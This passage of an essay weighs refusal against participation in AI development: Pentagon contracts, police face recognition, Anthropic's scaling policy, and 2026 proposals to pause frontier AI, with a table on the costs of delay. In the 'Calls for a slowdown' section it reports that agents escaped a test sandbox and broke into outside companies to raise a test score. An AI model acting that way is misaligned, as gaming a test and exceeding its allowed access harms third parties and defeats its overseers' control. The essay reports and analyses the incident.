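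How much a supplier can change also depends on its contract. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that Google has no right to veto the government's operational decisions and must adjust its safety filters on request, while OpenAI kept full control of its own safety systems. Google employees who stayed to influence the product would have little power to do so under such terms.

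Anthropic's participation also seems to have made Maven more powerful. CSIS repeats a rough estimate from an anonymous official in Manson's book that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. If the estimate is even half right, Anthropic sped up work it wanted to limit.

Anthropic can't be defended by saying that another company's model would have done the same, because that was not true at the time. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of research and engineering, said his department had depended on a single AI vendor and could not easily turn on other models, because connecting them to classified systems takes a lot of work. He added that the Pentagon would never again rely on one model. Even after SpaceX, OpenAI and Google had reached their agreements, CSIS found it unclear which of their models, if any, would become available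 in the Maven Smart System. If Anthropic had stayed out from the start, the Pentagon might have had to wait for a language model.

### Face recognition for the police

Three large companies refused to sell or limited the use of their face recognition products at almost the same time in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM's chief executive told Congress in a letter that the company no longer sold general-purpose face recognition. Amazon barred the police from using its Rekognition product for a year, and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to American police departments until the country had a national law on it.

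Specialist vendors kept selling face recognition to police. The best known, Clearview AI, had copied billions of photographs from websites without asking the people in them, so that a police officer could search for almost anyone. Amazon's police customers, by contrast, searched their own collections, such as mugshots. The evidence that the substitute is less careful is therefore much stronger here than in the Maven case, at least on consent.

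But Clearview was selling to the police before the big companies left, so their departure did not create it. It is also unclear whether they could have restrained it by staying. Maven had one customer, which chose its suppliers, whereas there are thousands of American police forces, and a force that wants to search billions of faces will not be satisfied with a careful product that searches mugshots. A careful builder displaces a careless one only if buyers prefer careful products or the law requires them.

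The withdrawals probably had little effect on prices or delivery, because specialist companies were already in business. Microsoft had not been selling to police departments, so its promise removed no product they used. The main safeguard the companies offered was to stay out themselves, which placed no limits on anyone else.

Amazon and Microsoft both called for legislation. Congress had passed no national law by June 2022, when Microsoft restricted its face software for customers in general, but some cities had acted. In 2019, San Francisco banned its own agencies, including the police, from using face recognition, and Boston did the same two weeks after the companies' announcements. Unlike a vendor's refusal, a city's ban applies whichever vendor is selling. The campaigns for these bans began before the announcements, so the companies deserve little credit for them, but a campaign is harder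 to dismiss as alarmist when a firm that makes the product also asks for a law.

### Taking part as cover

Shah and colleagues, who defend refusal in schools, dispute the premise that taking part does no harm of its own. They criticize what they call critical optimism, the belief that a technology has done real damage but that people can steer it towards good with the right guardrails. They argue that critics who hold this belief provide "rhetorical cover" for promoters who play down the harm. If the sternest critics still want to develop AI, Shah and colleagues ask, "what reason is there for the evangelists to stop?" They do not think the critics intend this.

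One of their examples is a university syllabus that tells students that using language models makes them complicit in the theft of labour, and then encourages them to use the models. Another is that President Biden's 2023 order warned of fraud, discrimination and lost jobs, while President Trump's 2025 order on AI in education never mentions harm, but both promote the spread of AI.

The syllabus is inconsistent, but it doesn't show that any company gained from the professor's criticism. The two orders are, if anything, evidence against the claim. The Trump administration promoted AI without quoting its critics, so promoters with enough power may not need critics to lend them credibility. A company that won over a doubtful buyer by pointing to the critics on its staff or advisory board would be evidence for the claim. That may well happen, but Shah and colleagues do not document a case.

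Critics who stay away have no influence in the meetings they miss, but the counter-reply that they shape nothing is false as a general rule. Disabled people who rejected accessibility overlays changed Carleton University's mind without working for a vendor. An insider knows more and hears of plans sooner, but her employer can overrule her and may forbid her to talk about what she has seen. An outsider can speak freely, though she often understands the product less well.

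A critic who stays can reduce the risk of legitimizing the work by saying in advance what would make her leave. Anthropic did something like this in its work for the Pentagon. It named two uses it would not allow and gave up the work when the Pentagon insisted on them. This kept promoters of those uses from claiming the company's approval, but promoters of faster targeting could still claim it because Anthropic had helped with that.

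Shah and colleagues concede that the spread of generative AI is virtually impossible to stop. This weakens their case less than it seems to, because a school board that declines a chatbot keeps it out of lessons even if the company keeps making it. The board's refusal helps less careful builders only if pupils turn to a worse tool on their own.

### Refusing together

Advocates of refusal also reply that companies can refuse together. A customer turned down by every supplier, rather than just one, has to build the system itself, change its terms or go without. In 2026 Anthropic was alone in refusing the Pentagon's terms. If OpenAI and Google had insisted on Anthropic's two restrictions in an enforceable form, the Pentagon would have had to choose between accepting them and losing the strongest models available to it.

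They had obvious reasons not to. Each company could expect the others to sign, and one that held out would lose the business and perhaps be punished as Anthropic was. Companies that agree among themselves not to sell may also break competition law. Coordination is easier when there are few suppliers. It had some chance with the models on classified networks, which come from a handful of companies, but almost none with police face recognition, which Clearview was already selling.

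Employees can coordinate too, which worked at Google in 2018. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that in 2026 the company signed within hours of a new protest. Google had still left a Pentagon drone-swarm contest in February, officially for lack of resources but, according to records reviewed by Bloomberg, after an internal ethics review. Refusal within Google therefore still covered one weapons programme, but no longer the supply of general-purpose models.

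### Buying time

Another reply is that delay is worth having even if the system arrives in the end. In the hypothetical police force, a two-year delay prevented as many wrongful arrests as the careful company's better software. Delay is worth much more if somebody uses it, for instance to pass a law or test the system independently. Boston's council needed only weeks to act, but at the United Nations time alone has not helped.

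Delay also loses whatever good the system would have done. Software that spots a child near a target could save the child. The member of the Maven team who blamed Google for the deaths in Kabul was making this point, though with weak evidence. A Google engineer who had opposed the contract complained that people always say AI will save lives without specifying how. Kraus answers that AI could notice civilians whom analysts miss, but thinks its overall effect on civilian deaths is unclear, partly because faster targeting may lead commanders to order more strikes. Anyone who recommends delay should therefore say which outcome they expect it to improve.

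### Building something else

Refusers can also build their own tools. Shah and colleagues mention a project by Indigenous people in New Zealand to use machine learning to keep the Māori language alive. The best-known work of this kind comes from Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster. It asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading sentences aloud and trained speech-recognition software on the recordings, which it kept under its own control instead of giving them to a large technology company. Te Hiku Media refused one way of building the software and used another, much as the First Nations groups in Canada replaced the government's health survey with their own.

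Shah and colleagues call such projects remarkable but doubt that governments and corporations will ever allow them to scale. But software for te reo Māori can be useful to the language's speakers without reaching 50 million American pupils. A community tool also answers the denial objection, because it gives people who refuse the commercial product something to use instead.

A careful speech recogniser only partly answers the ceding objection, because it doesn't stop a careless company from making another with recordings it finds online. It may make the company's version less attractive if the community has better recordings and won't sell them. This works for a language with a fairly small number of speakers who trust the broadcaster. It offers little help against targeting software, which no community needs an alternative to, or against frontier models, which cost far more to train than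 a broadcaster could afford.

### Anthropic's case for careful developers at the frontier

Anthropic makes the ceding argument for its own work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, it committed to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which the company's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

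Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research, and the world could become less safe.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could do or greatly speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. If it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models can make such an argument about their own models, Anthropic will delay until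 its protections are as good as theirs.

That leaves out a close race against less careful competitors, which is the situation the ceding argument is about. Anthropic has not promised to delay in such a race, although its April revision of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* made clear that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should (Anthropic, 2026). The July revision still contained an appendix on competitors (Anthropic, 2026).

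The old pledge was weaker than it looked. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review from the institute GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that a footnote had always let Anthropic relax its safeguards because of a competitor. The first version of the policy required an "extreme emergency", while the second required only that another developer was about to cross one of the same danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Until 2026, Anthropic began with strict safeguards that it might lower if others were lax. It now begins with modest ones that it will raise if others are careful or if it is well ahead.

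Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think it defensible. They think Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause, and that an honest account of what a company will do is better than a promise it won't keep. The old policy also discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered costly measures or a pause. But they worry that the company is now more likely to release models whose risks it considers unacceptable. A pause would have been a believable warning to governments because it would have cost Anthropic money. Reporting that the risk is too high will not have the same effect if the company releases the model anyway.

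### What the public can check

The public evidence strongly supports Anthropic's claim that others will build frontier models if it doesn't. Eleven other companies have published safety frameworks similar to its own, so there are at least a dozen developers, and three companies have agreed to supply the Pentagon with models for its classified networks. Outsiders can't say how soon the others would reach a given level of capability without Anthropic. A six-month difference might matter little, or a government might finally act in that time.

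The claim that the other builders are careless has much less support. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one, and some companies have added filters against bioweapons requests similar to its own. Anthropic writes that the scenario it fears, in which it pauses and lax competitors overtake it, "has not yet arisen". It forecasts that the scenario is likely enough to prepare for, but it would lose a great deal of money by pausing. Google's Pentagon contract shows a competitor accepting fewer restrictions on military use than Anthropic, but this may be a poor guide to how carefully Google guards against bioweapons.

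Anthropic's influence on other companies is the best evidence that a careful developer can change the industry from inside. Anthropic (2026) claims that its policy encouraged other companies to write frameworks and helped inform laws in California, New York and the European Union. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic published first and that the frameworks became a foundation for regulation. Some companies might have written frameworks anyway, but the order of events fits Anthropic's claim.

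This is only partly reassuring. Other companies copied a conditional refusal, in which the developer promised to stop at certain dangers unless it had the right safeguards. Anthropic has now removed that promise, and Williams and Freund fear that others will use this as an excuse to weaken their own. The laws also mainly require companies to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and Anthropic itself says that safety discussions have gained no real traction in the federal government.

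Anthropic claims that a developer has to be at the frontier to do useful safety research, but it gives little evidence for this. The claim is plausible for some research, since a company can examine its newest model before anyone else can. But outsiders test released models, and Anthropic doesn't say which of its safety findings it could have reached only as a leader. It also says that it introduced its stricter protections against chemical and biological weapons, which took effect in May 2025, alone and at reasonable cost, which suggests that caution has been practical so far.

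The premise that taking part doesn't speed up the race has the weakest support, and Anthropic's own reasoning counts against it. The company argues that a developer can't safely slow down while capable competitors advance. If so, its own advances put the same pressure on OpenAI and Google, which can cite Anthropic as a reason not to stop. Its work on Maven is a documented case of supplying a capability before any competitor was ready to. It is harder to establish whether Anthropic has sped up the whole field, and a company's sincerity about safety doesn't settle that question.

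Anthropic could make more of its case open to checking. It now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. In each one, it could state whether it believes it has a significant lead, what evidence it used, and what it would have delayed had it reached the opposite conclusion. Williams and Freund complain that the company mostly assesses itself and has to submit its reports to an independent reviewer only in narrow circumstances. They also argue that if the problem is that no developer can stop alone, Anthropic should be pressing governments much harder for rules that bind all developers.

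## Frontier AI: whether the answers hold when the refusal is a pause

A pause is a temporary halt to training or releasing more capable AI models. Anthropic once promised to pause alone if its models became too dangerous, and in 2026 many people in the industry began asking for ways to slow every developer at once. People who already use AI keep what they have during a pause, unlike the blind users who lost a service when Facebook stopped naming their friends in photos. But a pause delays whatever the next models would have done. If they would have cured diseases, some people will die waiting, so the complaint that refusal abandons people is most serious here.

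### Pausing, withdrawing and restricting

Suppose a blind woman reads her post with an AI app while the company behind it trains a better model. If the company pauses the training, she keeps the app and waits longer for an improvement. If it withdraws the current model, she has to find someone to read her letters. If it restricts one of the model's abilities, such as helping people break into computers, she will probably notice nothing.

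In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both postponed training. OpenAI also planned to release its Astra model broadly but reserved the strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of testers, according to Fried (2026) in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*.

A company can also finish a model and hold back its release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) distinguishes this from slowing development, because the company's capabilities keep growing while the public waits. A patient has a stronger complaint about a held-back release than about a training pause, since the model already exists and its owner can use it while she can't.

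### Calls for a slowdown

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment. They had broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, apparently to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

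A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called Pacing the Frontier. A copy of the signatory list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI, because no company or country wants to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to stop, but wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that they disagree among themselves.

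OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks after the break-in. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August but held back some smaller experiments, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a second reason for caution, which is that the company had early evidence that Astra might cross the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its safety rules.

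In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing the whole industry. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has started to speed up the development of its own successors, and that a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could cause catastrophic damage. He thinks "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger, provided that developers use the time for research on getting AI systems to do what people intend (alignment). He wants outside evaluators working inside each company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments, but he rules out halting training or technical progress.

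The lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI went further in the same month. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called coordinated pacing probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for a second time.

President Trump refused to slow AI, and the Associated Press reported in September that he had vowed never to "stifle" it. His administration preferred a voluntary agreement with the companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and a hotline with China for reporting incidents. China did not favor a slowdown either and called the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

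On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) explains that smaller-scale research continued, so the company will make up some of the lost time. Amodei's accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but asks for laws that would slow frontier AI development.

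Hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that the wish to empower people is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. The leaders also said that September's pause had come at a "real competitive cost".

Other people want a much longer delay. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) says developers should pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international deal. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years. In October, more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause of about ten years, enforced by producing only chips that can run existing models but can't practically train new ones. Nautilus interviews two of them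 in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

The companies' pauses so far have lasted weeks, and it is hard to argue that a six-week delay abandons anyone. The harm from waiting becomes serious only under proposals to pause for years.

### The argument that delay costs lives

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the argument bluntly in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which describes as a form of murder any deaths that AI could have prevented had people not held it back. Amodei makes it more personally. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable 50 years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei 2026) also refers to his earlier essay on possible advances in biology, neuroscience and economic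 development. He holds these hopes and still wants to go more slowly.

The most careful version of this objection comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers when people should build AI that far exceeds human intelligence. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Everyone alive will die eventually, so refusing the operation is not safe either.

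Bostrom takes a person-affecting stance, which counts only the effects on people who already exist. In the simplest of his models, launching superintelligence raises their life expectancy even if the chance of catastrophe is as high as 97 per cent. For example, someone with 40 years left would live about 1,400 years if superintelligence abolished ageing and disease. A 3 per cent chance of that gives them 42 years on average, which is more than the 40 they would otherwise have.

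This result compares only launching now with never launching, and it does not mean that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. People who want a pause propose launching later, or at least leaving that possible. If the risk is 20 per cent this year and would be 15 per cent next year, launching this year is better than never launching under the simple model, but waiting might still be much better.

Bostrom's fuller models account for safety research that lowers the risk over time, and for each extra year of life being worth less than the one before. In many of them, the best course is to move quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible, then pause briefly before full deployment. He also warns that badly designed pauses could do more harm than good. He therefore disagrees with Lifland mainly about when a pause should come and how long it should last. Amodei thinks the pause proposed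 in 2023 made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of the day, whereas today's are an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. If researchers learn most about safety from the most capable systems, a late pause is more useful than an early one. But it is also riskier, because developers have to recognise when to stop and then do so.

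### A rough sum

A delay breaks even when the number of people who die because of it equals the number a catastrophe would kill multiplied by the reduction in the chance of catastrophe. To illustrate, suppose a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. If 1 million people die because of a year's delay, the delay must cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.0125 percentage points (1 million divided by 8 billion), or one chance in 8,000, to break even. If 60 million die, it must cut the chance by 0.75 percentage points.

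Roughly sixty million people die each year from all causes. Using that figure assumes that the new models would prevent every death immediately, so it is close to the greatest harm a year of delay could do to people now alive. The table shows by how many percentage points delays of various lengths would need to reduce the risk.

| Length of delay | If each year costs 1 million lives | If each year costs 60 million lives |
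|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 0.0014 | 0.087 |
| One year | 0.0125 | 0.75 |
| Two years | 0.025 | 1.5 |
| Ten years | 0.125 | 7.5 |

Suppose two years of safety work would lower the chance of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 8 per cent. The delay would then be worth it even if 60 million lives were lost in each year of waiting. If the work would lower the chance only to 9 per cent, the delay would be worth it at 1 million lives lost a year but not at 60 million.

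Counting years of life instead of lives favours delay if lifespans stay as they are now, because many people who die in any year are old. If each person who died in a given year lost 10 years of life, and the average person killed in a catastrophe lost 40, the break-even point for a one-year delay would fall from 0.75 to about 0.19 percentage points. Someone who shares Bostrom's hopes could reply that a person who dies just before superintelligence cures ageing loses centuries. But people killed in the catastrophe would lose centuries too, so the break-even point would return to 0.75.

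### What the sum leaves out

The calculation depends on how much a delay would reduce the chance of AI killing everyone, which nobody can estimate precisely. Engineers can count past aeroplane crashes, but there are no past cases of AI killing everyone, so nobody can measure a change of one in 8,000 in the chance of it. Sensible people could disagree about whether a year's delay would cut the risk by five percentage points or not at all.

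A delay doesn't reduce the risk by itself, either. Amodei argues that the chance of disaster isn't fixed but depends on what developers do. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists what he would use the extra time for: better monitoring and containment, alignment research, ways to see what happens inside a model, and stronger testing. Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough to make superintelligence safe. If he is right, a short pause might do little to make AI safer, and the table shows that a long one would do much more harm.

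A pause could also increase the risk if less careful developers took the lead. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. An American slowdown would also slow the companies following behind, so it would probably use up only part of the lead, according to the analysis. Delays of several months therefore look fairly safe, but a ten-year pause by the United States alone looks much less so, which is why Lifland wants China included.

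The sum also counts all lives lost to delay equally. Bostrom finds that giving extra weight to the worst off favours an even earlier launch, which makes sense if superintelligence would help them. But many poor people die of illnesses that doctors already know how to treat, often after reaching a clinic. A new drug would do little for a patient whose clinic misdiagnoses her. The deaths caused by a pause may therefore be mostly among people who can already get good care, although superintelligence might also make good care cheap for everyone.

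The slow spread of benefits reduces the harm of a delay less than one might expect. Suppose new models would save nobody at first, then steadily more people, reaching 20 million a year after 20 years of trials and clinic-building. Launching a year late would mean saving about 1 million fewer people in each of those 20 years, or 20 million in all. The harm would be much smaller if progress were limited by the trials and clinics rather than the model. A health ministry could train nurses and build clinics during the pause, and treatments would then spread faster when they came.

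The calculation also leaves out people who do not exist yet. Extinction would prevent every later generation, and counting those people would justify much longer delays for much smaller reductions in risk. Bostrom left them out deliberately. He opens the web version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by warning that other important factors would affect which timeline is best. When readers questioned the person-affecting stance, he replied there that he would not argue it was correct. But counting future people can justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today, including the death of a patient who would have lived if developers had hurried.

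People who agree about the odds may still disagree about whether to take the gamble. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the positions of both Bostrom and Amodei abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI might kill him before he is 65. He belongs to the group whose interests Bostrom's paper considers, and he would rather not take the gamble yet.

### Today's models would stay

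Refusers' best answer to the charge that they take useful tools away is that a pause leaves current models in use. Most of the benefits researchers have measured came from models that are now old. The blind people who tested image descriptions and the clinicians in Nairobi used GPT-4o, and the pupils in Benin City used GPT-4. If a pause started tomorrow, all these people would still have those models or better ones.

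A pause would still have drawbacks for some disabled people. AI image descriptions still contain errors that blind people cannot easily catch, so they have good reason to want the next improvement. But some improvements do not depend on a more capable model. Developers could use a pause to build apps that show where several models' descriptions disagree.

The plan for special chips shows how a pause could keep today's tools running. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley and one of its authors, told Nautilus that chips built only to run models do so very efficiently. Their makers could set them to run only approved models. That would protect the woman who needs her letters read, provided the approved list included a model that works for her. She would need to know who draws up the list, and whether a company could retire an old model without offering a replacement.

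### Where there is no substitute

Many everyday uses of AI have a human or low-tech substitute, but there is no such substitute for a cure that nobody has found yet. The nearest alternative to a future model is a scientist working with today's models, and nobody knows how much longer she would take to find a treatment.

Someone with two years to live can reasonably say that she might die because of a two-year pause. It is fair to reply that no developer can promise her a cure and that a catastrophe would kill her too, but not that she has lost nothing because the cure never existed. Governments that impose a pause could also pay for medical research that uses existing models, whereas Illinois banned AI therapy without funding an alternative. This research would not fully replace the lost progress, but funding it would show that the governments had considered the harm of waiting.

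### One model for every use

Exemptions are much harder to make for frontier AI. Microsoft could keep age and emotion estimates in its app for blind people while withdrawing them from other customers, because it could isolate those features. A general-purpose model learns medicine, programming and persuasion in the same training process, so nobody can pause its progress in hacking while letting its progress in drug discovery continue.

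Restricting a finished model's uses is difficult for a similar reason. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay by a strategist at OpenAI, describes finding software flaws as a dual-use ability. In autumn 2026, frontier AI systems found serious flaws in some of the internet's core infrastructure, and people hurried to repair them before attackers could use the same ability. A request to find the weak points in a program may come from its defender or from a thief. For Astra, OpenAI decided who may use the full ability instead of which purposes to allow.

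Such limits affect people who have done nothing wrong. Amelia Glaese, the OpenAI vice-president in charge of safety, said that the extra security measures might "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work". A large bank can probably arrange access to the full model, while a volunteer who maintains free software may not know how to ask. She has to defend her program with a weaker model while attackers look for any way to get a stronger one. OpenAI could reduce the unfairness by letting small projects apply under published criteria, as Microsoft did for face recognition.

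Legislators could exempt specialised models, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins, from a pause. These models can help medical researchers but can't write computer viruses. The exemption would save some of the benefits of medical AI, but not those that depend on a single system able to read papers, plan experiments and write code. Legislators would also have to decide when a specialised model becomes general, and companies would have an incentive to put that point as late as possible.

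The other exemption would cover safety work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to develop its successor, except for work on safety. The exemption's purpose makes sense, but it is unclear what would count as safety work. Software that helps a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful, so a company could describe much of its ordinary work as safety. An inspector with access to the company's records could catch the worst abuses, which is one reason Amodei wants outside evaluators inside the companies.

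Amodei prefers a conditional pause to an open-ended one. A model that reached a certain level of ability would need evidence of particular safety properties before its developer could take it further or release it. Developers would know what would end the delay, and safe progress could continue. But somebody has to choose the checkpoints, and he has not proposed values for them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or how the company would realise that it couldn't. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every developer. The answer matters because such a pause would address Amodei's worry about authoritarian states but would still delay the medical advances he hopes for.

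### Consent to a pause

A college that wants to ban planning software can first ask its students with ADHD, but pausing frontier AI development affects everyone, and so does continuing it. Patients who might die waiting have not agreed to the delay, and nobody outside the AI companies has agreed to the risk of a catastrophe.

Several proposals appeal to public agreement without explaining how to get it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people had signed it, including five Nobel laureates and figures from the political left and right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. The ban is a conditional refusal because it would end once those conditions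 were met, but people could argue for decades over whether buy-in was strong enough.

In a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman says society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI's plan relies on an agreement among companies and gives governments no particular role. The plan doesn't specify the first limit, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Anthropic's plan gives the decision to legislators and a qualified agency, which is closer to public consent, but the legislators would be American. The United States and China, the two countries best placed to slow frontier AI, together have only about a fifth of the world's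 people.

A vote of the whole world would not settle the matter either, because a majority could deny some patients their only hope by voting for a pause, or expose everybody else to a danger they could not avoid by voting against one. One consideration in favour of a pause is that people can end it if they come to regret it, but nobody can undo a catastrophe. Ending a pause would not help patients who had died during it, however, which is a good reason to review a pause often and to let patients' organisations take part.

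### Who speaks in the debate

The best-known appeals of 2026 came from people close to the technology. Employees of AI companies signed the July statement, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI wrote the essays, and researchers at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada proposed the special chips. They know a great deal about the risks, but they can't establish what a patient in Nairobi would think of a two-year delay. The example of the single mother in São Paulo can't establish what people like her would think either, because she is invented.

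Both sides of this argument also make the mistake of speaking for other people. Someone who says a pause would sacrifice the poor should say which poor people told them so. The hopeful young people Payal Arora describes in the Global South were mostly talking about using phones, running small businesses and making videos, all of which they can do with today's models. Their enthusiasm doesn't show that they want faster training, or that they would welcome a delay decided in Washington.

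Disabled people's organisations have been more specific about what they want from AI. In its white paper, the American Foundation for the Blind asks for privacy, easy access to a human and enforceable rules on hiring algorithms. None of these is a demand for or against a pause. A blind person might oppose a pause because more capable models might give more accurate descriptions, while a disabled job seeker might support one because it would give legislators time to write the hiring rules.

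But a pause would also leave harmful uses of AI in place. An employer whose software marks down disabled applicants could keep using it during the pause, and so could an insurer whose algorithm wrongly denies coverage for treatment. People who want protection from these systems need a different kind of refusal, directed at particular uses, whether or not frontier development slows.
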